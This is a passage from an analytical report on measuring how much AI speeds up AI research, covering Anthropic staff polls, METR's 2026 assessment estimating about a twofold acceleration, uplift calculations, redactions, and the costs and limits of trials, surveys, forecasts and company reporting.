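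Anthropic could settle some of this with data it already has or could easily collect. Knowing how researchers divided their time before AI and how they divide it now would narrow the estimates of both σ and β. Stripping unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code would show how much of the increase is padding.

### Staff polls in later system cards

Anthropic does not appear to have made the staff poll a fixed part of its reports. The Opus 4.5 card had a section on an internal survey of model use, and the Opus 4.7 card discussed the poll about Mythos Preview again. The AI research part of the Claude Opus 4.8 card, published in May 2026, had sections on the model's mistakes compared with human researchers and on the trend in its capabilities, but none on staff surveys. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had less need of a new poll to argue that the model had not crossed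 the threshold.

Claude Mythos 5 was stronger than Mythos Preview, so that reasoning did not apply. In its summary of the evidence on automated research, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below its human engineers and on the expected trendline. It added that METR's testing was consistent with this conclusion.

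## METR's 2026 assessment of research speed inside Anthropic

Staff polls and counts of code describe what individual researchers produce, but Anthropic's safety threshold concerns how fast its models improve. In the autumn of 2026, METR used the company's internal records to estimate its research acceleration, which is how much faster a company improves its models than it did in an earlier period, whatever the cause. METR estimated a factor of about two.

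### What METR could see

METR assessed research speed inside Anthropic at the company's invitation and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI, and the computing power used to train models.

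In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a fuller list from METR's report. According to that list, METR also saw measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR relied largely on data Anthropic supplied. On October 15, two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic announced it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices.

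Anthropic did not pay METR, which is funded by donations, but it let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the headline estimate is the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

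### One score from many benchmarks

The main measurement that METR could publish comes from benchmarks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated by August and no longer showed gains. An index that combines many benchmarks can remain useful for longer because its harder tests can still separate new models after the easier ones have saturated.

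METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

P is the expected score, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Epoch AI estimates capabilities and difficulties together from a large table of scores, so it can compare two models even if they took different tests. When C is far above D for every strong model, P is close to 100% for all of them, and the benchmark provides little information about which is better. The index then depends on the harder benchmarks in the table, so people still need to keep making harder ones.

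Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To measure acceleration, an evaluator plots the scores against time and fits one straight line up to a chosen date and a steeper or shallower one after it. If the first line rises by b₁ points a year and the second by b₂, then

acceleration = b₂ / b₁

Calculating this ratio requires choosing where the line bends, though not deciding which score would be dangerous, and that choice can change the result a great deal. Anthropic had tried several dates for the bend when it released Mythos Preview in April. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, growth went from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The second estimate relied on only two months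 of progress after the bend.

METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The table shows its results, as Bot Mutiny reports them, and converts each into how much progress at the earlier pace Anthropic would now make in a year.

| METR's estimate | Acceleration | Earlier progress now made in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 | 23 months |
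| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Overall judgment | About 2 | About 24 months |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 16 to 36 months |

The confidence interval covers chance variation within the main analysis, and the third row shows how the result varies when METR changes the analysis. A value of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had barely sped up. Most of the evidence therefore favours some acceleration, but the index alone can't establish that progress has doubled.

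Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in the system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that argument harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

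METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress seem faster than it was and be a reason to lower the estimate of 1.9. For example, if an old model deserved 140 points but received 135, and a new one correctly received 165, the gain would look like 30 points instead of 25. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. That would make the rivals' scores a poorer guide to real progress and be a reason to keep the estimate of 1.9. Other developers may also have sped up less than Anthropic, in which case both figures could be right.

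METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so progress there may be faster than in planning research or managing an ambiguous project, which Anthropic's staff had named as weaknesses of Opus 4.6. The acceleration in the abilities a researcher's job requires could therefore be smaller than the 1.9 on the index.

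### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. Models at that time could do little AI research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. A new approach to training can apparently speed up progress a lot even when AI does little of the research.

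METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so almost all of it comes after that change. The acceleration since October 2025 is therefore in addition to the earlier one and needs a separate explanation.

According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Another possible cause is that Anthropic started hiring much faster, since staff growth at a constant percentage rate should not make a company speed up. METR had the headcount data to examine this. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, assumes that the human workforce has kept growing at about its old rate.

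METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. For example, if Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year on the index and now gains 20, an 80% share would mean that AI accounts for eight of the ten extra points and other changes account for two.

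Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons behind the 80% are redacted. METR also had no control arm working without Claude, so it had to compare Anthropic with its own past, and the company's staff, methods and computers have all changed since then. Interviews and internal records can help separate the effects of these changes from the effect of AI, because employees often know why a project went faster. But they still have to imagine how long it would have taken without AI, as survey respondents do.

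AI may also have helped researchers during the baseline period. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% productivity gain in August 2025, two months before that period ended. If even part of that gain was real, comparing 2026 with the baseline understates how much AI speeds up research relative to having no AI.

### Twelve times the output and twice the progress

Cotra writes that Anthropic's staff informally reported their own uplift from the company's internal models as about 12 times, compared with about four times in the March poll. The twelvefold and twofold figures could both be right, because the first concerns how much researchers get done and the second concerns how fast the models improve.

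Cotra worked out roughly how large an uplift a doubling of progress would require. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. If algorithms account for a share a of normal progress, and AI makes that part m times as fast without affecting the growth in compute, overall progress changes by a factor of

G = a × m + (1 − a)

Setting G to 2 gives m = 1 + 1/a. This makes m 2.5 if algorithms account for two thirds of progress, as Ryan Greenblatt had assumed, and 3 if they account for half. Cotra also estimated about 2.5 to 3, but widened the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

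Like Greenblatt, Cotra assumed that the speed of research depends on both labor and computing power for experiments, but she gave the two equal weight. If computing power stays on its old path, making the staff L times as fast speeds up their research by a factor of √L. For research to go m times as fast, the staff must therefore be m² times as fast, which is between 4 and 9.

Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10, because improvements get harder to find. Suppose each improvement takes 10% more work than the one before. If a company finds improvements twice as fast, the work needed for each one also grows twice as fast. The growth in staff and computers that sustained the old pace would not sustain the new one, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing.

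Cotra, like Greenblatt, uses "an uplift of 10" to mean that researchers do everything 10 times as fast. Staff who reported an uplift of 12 may have meant something looser, such as how much faster they finish the tasks that AI helps with most.

Cotra thinks the calculated 10 matches the reported 12 surprisingly well, but stresses that much higher or lower values are plausible. The match is weak support for the staff's number because almost any answer they were likely to give would have fallen within the calculated range. Under the range of assumptions Greenblatt considered in the spring, doubling AI progress could take an uplift of anywhere from 3.7 to 21, even before allowing for harder problems.

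The same formula shows that the index is a weak check on the accuracy of the self-reports. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, a true uplift of 12 gives ⅔ × √12 + ⅓, or about 2.6 times the old pace. If the staff overestimated by a factor of two and the true uplift was 6, progress is about 2.0 times the old pace. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both values.

METR took its published measurement from the index, so nobody at Anthropic had to guess their own productivity, though METR still had to use judgment to interpret the result. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that the survey of 16 staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and an informal figure with even less information about who answered deserves no more weight.

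### A threshold of two and an estimate just below it

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises them, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation is responsible, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

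In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version Anthropic gave METR added a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR published a companion review of the report's section on automated research. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version corresponded to an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

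The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not have known how close that estimate was to the threshold, or that the company considered it plausible that it had crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of the threshold. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had also published a summary that was firmer than the evidence behind it.

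METR concluded in the review that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, which is close to what Anthropic had written privately. The threshold marks when the company should take more care, so models can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low.

Cotra goes further, concluding from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. That depends partly on how to read the second condition. If it requires that overall progress has doubled and that AI is plausibly the main reason, Anthropic has met it. If it requires AI by itself to double the pace, METR's central guesses fall slightly short, since 80% of a doubling speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.8. The wording in Cotra's summary favours the first reading, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the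 answer could change under either one.

Anthropic moved closer to Cotra's position during the autumn. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and Cotra quotes the filing for its stock market listing, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Greenblatt's sceptical analysis of the fourfold poll had implied an acceleration of about 1.18. METR's estimate suggests that his forecast for the year was too low, although a value of 1.3 would not surprise METR.

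Unreleased models make the question harder for outsiders to settle. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. When METR judged Opus 4.6 low-risk, it relied heavily on months of public use without a credible report of automated research. A model that only Anthropic uses will never have such a record, even if it speeds up research more than any public model.

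### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, whereas it had removed nothing from METR's review in May. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and wrote that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information.

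Brinsa objects that "the public got the verdict without the evidence." For example, METR found no obvious obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is among its most important findings for forecasting. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind this finding, so readers cannot tell whether METR had ruled out, say, a shortage of computing power for experiments or had simply seen no sign of one yet.

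According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what to make of it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment in interpreting the evidence, as well as its honesty. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes the case stronger, which goes further than METR's own description.

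Three weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It argued that evaluators with deep access could examine this material and publish their reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's assessment when the Associated Press asked (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

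Safety is a valid reason for some of the secrecy. If the evidence describes methods that make AI research faster, publishing it could speed up every other developer. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell how much each reason contributed. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were acceptable in exchange for getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress should subpoena the full version.

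A second team with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web wrote after the August report that the trust had not asked for one.

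## What the cases share: reliability, cost and time

This table compares seven cases, the last of which is METR's assessment of Anthropic. The times run from the first responses or measurements to publication, except for the survey of 16 staff. Its time is the gap between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is probably the longest the survey could have taken.

| Case and people | Sample | Comparison | Time to publication | Result | Main weakness |
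|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial, open-source developers | 16 people, 246 tasks | AI allowed or forbidden | 5 months | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | Few people, all working on code they knew very well |
| Late-2025 trial, open-source developers | 57 people, over 800 tasks | AI allowed or forbidden | 6 months | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones | People and tasks likely to gain most stayed out |
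| 2025 laboratory trial, biology novices | 153 people | AI and internet, or internet only | 8 months | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Only nine successes in total |
| Survey on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic staff | 16 people | The model and an entry-level researcher | Under 3 months | 11 thought a replacement unlikely, 5 first gave higher answers | Lowest answer covered 0% to 50% |
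| 2026 survey, technical workers | 349 people | Work with AI and imagined work without it | 3 months | Work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much | About 2% of people emailed took part |
| Poll on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff | 130 people | Output with AI and imagined output without it | 1 month | About 4 times the output | Loosely defined question, unchecked answers |
| 2026 assessment of Anthropic | One company | Recent and earlier progress | 3 months | Models improving about twice as fast | Most of the key evidence redacted |

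The results can't be ranked because they measure different things, from minutes per task to the pace of a whole company. The weaknesses are easier to compare, and many are familiar to people who run uplift trials.

### Interviews with people who run trials

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of AI uplift, most of them randomized controlled trials (RCTs). They approached 53 people, found first through published studies and then through referrals, and held the interviews in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which 15 were randomized trials and six were about biology. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, so METR's first trial was unusually small and Active Site's laboratory trial was slightly larger than most.

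Two people independently coded each transcript for recurring themes. From these themes, Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems and nine possible solutions. They also classified the problems by what each puts in doubt: whether a study measures what it is meant to, whether AI caused the difference, or whether the result holds elsewhere.

The interviews show what worries experienced researchers, but not how often each problem occurs or how much it distorts the results. Only one of the 16 researchers worked at an AI company. The interviews took place just as METR was starting its late-2025 trial, and the nine problems they identified do not include the one that most damaged that trial, people's refusal to work without AI.

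### Models that change during a study

An AI company can update a model, its safety filters or its tools partway through a trial without telling anyone, whereas the pill in a drug trial stays the same throughout. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who noticed, while preparing a cybersecurity study, that a model had begun to refuse more requests. The researcher could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues consider such changes the only problem on their list with little precedent in other fields.

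When a model is updated during a trial, the effect on the results depends on who gets the new version. If only some participants get it, differences between people get mixed up with differences between models. If everyone using AI gets it at once, the comparison with the control arm remains fair, but the result is an average over both versions. For example, if AI reduces task time by 10% in the first half of a trial and 30% in the second, the trial will report about 20%, which understates the newer version's effect.

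METR's two developer trials were exposed to this problem because participants could choose their own tools. The 19% slowdown is an average over work with models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the late-2025 trial took place while developers were switching to coding agents. Active Site's participants mostly used models from June 2025. METR asked 349 people about AI tools in general, so the survey's medians also cover a mixture of models.

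Paskov and colleagues suggest that AI companies guarantee researchers access to a fixed, labelled model version for the length of a study. METR's pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 shows another reason to keep old versions available. When the older model is the control, nobody can repeat the comparison after the company retires it.

### Control arms that use AI anyway

One interviewee contrasted AI trials with drug trials, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug. In an AI trial, anyone with a phone can get a chatbot. People in the control group may also pick up methods from friends in the AI group, especially if they share a laboratory or classroom.

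If AI has the same effect on everyone who uses it, the dilution is easy to calculate:

measured difference = (u₁ − u₀) × effect of using AI

Here u₁ is the share of the AI arm that uses AI and u₀ is the share of the control arm that does. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet arm reported using AI. Even if they had used it as much as everyone in the AI arm, the trial would have captured about 95% of the effect. METR found AI use in a similar share of recorded control tasks, three of 54.

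Anthropic's 2026 trial with social scientists was much more diluted. For data cleaning, 34% of those offered Claude Code used AI, compared with 25% of the control group. With a 9-point difference in use, the measured difference between the groups would be only 9% of AI's effect on data cleaning. The number of participants needed rises with the square of the dilution, so detecting the effect would take 1 / 0.09², or about 120 times as many people as a trial in which everyone in the treatment group used AI and no one in the control group did.

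Paskov and colleagues list several remedies, including restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to breaking the rules. These work best in a laboratory or classroom and are much less practical for programmers working on their own projects at home. A prize for good results also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

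Researchers also have to decide what "without AI" means. Early trials of GitHub Copilot compared it with code editors that already completed words and lines. As AI becomes part of search engines and office software, a control arm with no AI resembles normal work less. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which tools the AI replaces and choose a control that suits the decision the trial is meant to inform.

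### Differences in skill and expectations

People also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model but thought the same person might succeed with it after six months of practice. Several cases show signs of such differences. Most developers in METR's first trial were new to Cursor, and 40% of Active Site's AI arm never uploaded an image. Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers had used coding agents for seven months on average.

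Researchers can test participants' skill beforehand and balance it between the groups, or give everyone training. Active Site gave a four-hour course, while METR covered Cursor in part of a 30-minute call. The right amount of training depends on the research question. A study of typical users should include people who use AI badly, but a study of what a determined attacker could achieve should not, because an attacker has time to practise.

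An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that evaluators often confuse how well people use a model now with how well they will use it several years after its release. A trial measures current use, but later use often matters more for safety. Training participants for longer would narrow the gap, but it can't cover techniques that users haven't discovered yet.

Participants almost always know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect their work. Someone who expects AI to solve a problem may give up sooner when it fails, or try harder because success seems possible. Active Site did not tell the staff who judged the samples which group each sample came from. This prevented biased scoring but could not change what participants expected. Trials that compare two models could also hide from participants which model they are using.

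### Other people, tasks and settings

Researchers usually can't recruit the people they are most concerned about. No trial can enlist bioterrorists, so Active Site studied mostly undergraduates in Boston. Cost also limits recruitment. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers charge too much for their time.

Each task also stands in for a wider set of tasks. An interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. Active Site tested one set of laboratory steps, and Anthropic's survey of 16 staff used AI research as a proxy for every other field. In both cases, evaluators wanted to show that a model was not dangerous, which is the hardest conclusion to extend from one task to another.

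Readers need to know what the researchers did to judge how far a result extends. An interviewee complained that AI companies' system cards often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Anthropic initially gave few details of its 130-person poll and removed most of the important evidence from METR's assessment. Three of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably never become public because of security or commercial concerns.

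Paskov and colleagues propose sharing sensitive details with a limited group of reviewers and building common libraries of tasks so that different teams' results are easier to compare. Shared tasks would also spread the cost of development. As with benchmarks, though, tasks that circulate widely may end up in a model's training data.

The paper's main advice is to base policy on several studies with different designs. Agreement between studies is much weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Respondents to Anthropic's poll and METR's survey both had to imagine their work without AI, so similar results would not show that their answers were right.

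### What each study cost

The table compares the $49,000 that METR (2026) paid its survey respondents with the costs of the three trials. It assumes that tasks in the late-2025 trial took two hours on average, as they did in the first trial.

| Study | Estimated cost | Per participant | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of technical workers | $49,000 | $140 | Payments to respondents |
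| Early-2025 developer trial | $74,000 | $4,600 | Payments for 246 tasks at $150 an hour |
| Late-2025 developer trial | $80,000 | $1,400 | Payments for 800 tasks at $50 an hour |
| Laboratory trial | $1.9 million | $12,400 | METR's figure for the trial's cost |

The late-2025 figure is the least certain. If tasks took four hours on average, payments would total $160,000. At the first trial's rate of pay, the total would have been $240,000 even if tasks averaged two hours.

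The estimates for METR's own studies leave out the salaries of the staff who designed them, recruited participants and analyzed the results. Those salaries could easily exceed the payments to participants, so the survey's advantage over the first developer trial may be larger or smaller than the table suggests. The laboratory figure is probably much more complete. If everyone had attended all 156 hours, the laboratory trial would have cost about $80 per participant-hour, just over half the $150 an hour that METR paid programmers in its first trial for their time alone. The laboratory trial was expensive mainly because it involved 153 people over eight weeks.

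Anthropic's polls required only staff time. If each of the 130 respondents spent ten minutes on the Mythos Preview poll, the total was about 22 hours. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half people worked on METR's assessment for just over 11 weeks, which is around 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. That excludes the time Anthropic employees spent answering questions and assembling data.

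A new benchmark can cost more than any of these except the laboratory trial, but evaluators can run it on each new model for little more than the price of computing power. They have to recruit people again for each new trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described reviewers asking for the same study on another model, as though it were a benchmark that anyone could rerun.

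### Why trials are becoming more expensive

METR expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI increases. Suppose a task takes one hour with AI and k hours without it. If a coin toss decides which method a participant uses, researchers pay for an average of

(k + 1) / 2 hours per task

This is 1.1 hours if AI makes the work 1.2 times as fast, and 5.5 hours if it makes the work 10 times as fast.

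Participants may also want a higher rate to put up with the slower work. One developer told METR that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. If researchers had to raise pay from $50 to $150 an hour while the average task went from 1.1 to 5.5 hours, the cost per task would rise 15-fold, from $55 to $825, and some people would still refuse to take part.

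However, larger effects are easier to detect. For the same variation between tasks, the number of tasks needed to detect a speedup is inversely proportional to the square of its logarithm, so showing that AI makes people three times as fast takes about 36 times fewer tasks than showing that it makes them 1.2 times as fast. Trials that test only whether AI helps at all could therefore be getting cheaper. But evaluators increasingly need to know whether the true speedup is 1.5 or 2.5, which takes about as many tasks as ever and requires the people who gain most to agree to take part.

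### How quickly results go out of date

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. If that rate continues, a model that was the best available d months ago has a horizon equal to this fraction of the current best:

2^(−d/3.6)

The next table applies the formula to the times between first data and publication.

| Delay | Share of the newest models' horizon | Cases with this delay |
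|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | Mythos Preview poll |
| 3 months | 56% | Survey of 349 workers, assessment of Anthropic |
| 5 months | 38% | Early-2025 developer trial |
| 6 months | 31% | Late-2025 developer trial |
| 8 months | 21% | Laboratory trial |

At the current pace of progress, similar studies would face these delays. Progress was slower in 2025, when METR first reported a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, an eight-month-old model's horizon would still be 45% of the newest model's. The calculation also relies on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, so it may be a poor guide to progress in biology.

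Uplift seems to change more slowly than the horizon. At the current rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, but respondents to METR's survey thought the value of their work with AI had risen from 1.3 to 2 times that of their unaided work between March 2025 and March 2026. An old estimate of average productivity may therefore be less outdated than the table suggests. An estimate of whether a novice can complete a difficult project could change much faster, because one missing ability can block the whole project.

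Delay affects reassuring results more than worrying ones. If a trial shows that a model helps people do something dangerous, a stronger successor will usually help them at least as much, unless the developer adds better safeguards. But if a trial finds no benefit, the next model may provide one, so results that evaluators use as upper bounds go out of date sooner.

Researchers can shorten some of the delay. Most of Active Site's eight months came after the experiment ended, while METR published its early-2025 trial within weeks of collecting its last data. A team could also share its results with AI companies and governments before the full paper is ready.

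### Trials before a release

A trial can inform a release decision only if it finishes before the release. No team could have finished any of the three trials in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Paskov and colleagues describe a general conflict between speed and rigor, because a careful study of long tasks may take months or years, and both the model and the question may change in the meantime.

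Shorter trials could be fast enough to run on an unreleased model. Each participant in METR's fixed-task pilot worked for eight active hours, so a developer with the task and participants ready in advance could run a similar comparison within a week or two. METR published the pilot as a research note, which had less review than its usual research posts.

An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release technology in stages, and could work with academics to turn these releases into experiments. For instance, an AI company could give a new model to a random half of its research teams two weeks before the others, so nobody would have to work without AI. But teams that share code would affect each other's results, and two weeks may be too short to see any effect on research.

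Both designs measure how much a new model adds beyond an old one, while safety thresholds usually concern the total effect of AI. Evaluators could estimate the total effect by multiplying the gains from successive models, but the errors would accumulate. If each comparison had an independent error of about 20%, the product of four would have an error of about 40%. Evaluators would also need a trustworthy estimate of the first model's effect.

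For measuring the total effect, trials are now more useful for calibrating faster methods than for judging each release. An evaluator could survey staff about every new model and once a year run a trial with some of the same people. The trial would show how far the survey answers were from the measured effect, and the evaluator could adjust later surveys accordingly. Of the seven cases, only METR's early-2025 trial allows this comparison. The developers in that trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

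The correction would go out of date. If people reported being three times as fast, dividing by a correction factor of 1.5 would give an estimated speedup of 2. But if they had become better judges since that factor was measured, and now overestimated by a factor of only 1.1, the true speedup would be about 2.7. A yearly trial would at least show whether the correction was stable enough to use.

### Expert forecasts

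Surveys and trials describe existing models, whereas forecasters can make predictions about later ones. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, reports a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

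METR defined progress as growth in "effective compute," which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This is a demanding standard because growth compounds. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

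The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Neither group thought AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would be very informative, since many already expected it by 2027.

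The pilot is too small for its probabilities to guide a release decision. Some participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and some appeared to have interpreted the questions differently. For four extreme social outcomes, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained under the assumption that progress had tripled in speed.

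Forecasts of AI uplift have also been both too high and too low. Forecasters expected Active Site's trial to find a much larger benefit than it did, while Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of research acceleration for 2026 was well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

Forecasting can still help evaluators choose what to measure. The pilot suggests that a good test of month-long research projects would change more minds than another set of day-long tasks. But one person's 160-hour attempt at such a project would cost $24,000 at $150 an hour.

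### Regular reporting by AI companies

AI companies already hold much of the relevant data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking how much AI research is automated and the effects of that automation. They include staff surveys and trials, along with records of how researchers spend their time, what companies use their computers for, and which actions AI systems may take without approval.

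Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as highly feasible and trials as moderately feasible. They particularly recommend comparing safety teams with teams that make models more capable, because AI might speed up one kind of research more than the other. This comparison can still be accurate when the self-reports are not. If one team reports a threefold gain and another a twofold gain, and both overestimate by a factor of 1.5, the first team's true gain is still 1.5 times the second's. The comparison would fail if safety researchers were more cautious in their answers, as METR's staff may have been.

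Software that classifies what is on researchers' screens could record how they divide their time. This would help with estimates such as Kwa's, which depends heavily on how much of the day researchers spent coding before AI. Software installed now can't measure that earlier period, and employees may object to the monitoring.

Financial measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing power rather than people, which should rise as AI takes over human work. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on staff, so the share is 80%. If it doubles its computing budget for a larger training run, the share rises to 89% even if AI has taken over no more work. Headcount could mislead too, since a company may hire more people while AI makes each of them more valuable.

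Several of the proposed measures concern the risk that people may no longer be able to check AI's work, which none of the seven cases measured directly. A company could randomly sample AI-written code and data analyses, and record how many contained serious mistakes and how carefully someone had reviewed them. A rising number of mistakes under the same level of review would be an early warning, even if productivity looked excellent.

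Regular reports would be most useful if the questions and definitions stayed the same. Anthropic's staff polls changed in size, participants and wording, so the rise from a twofold to a fourfold gain is hard to interpret. A fixed quarterly survey might still misstate the size of the gain, but it would show the trend if the error stayed roughly constant.

Companies may be unwilling to publish the more sensitive figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially, such as how companies divide their computing power between kinds of research, and publish industry-wide totals. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions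 could affect its future access to companies. A legal duty to report would make regulators less dependent on companies' goodwill.
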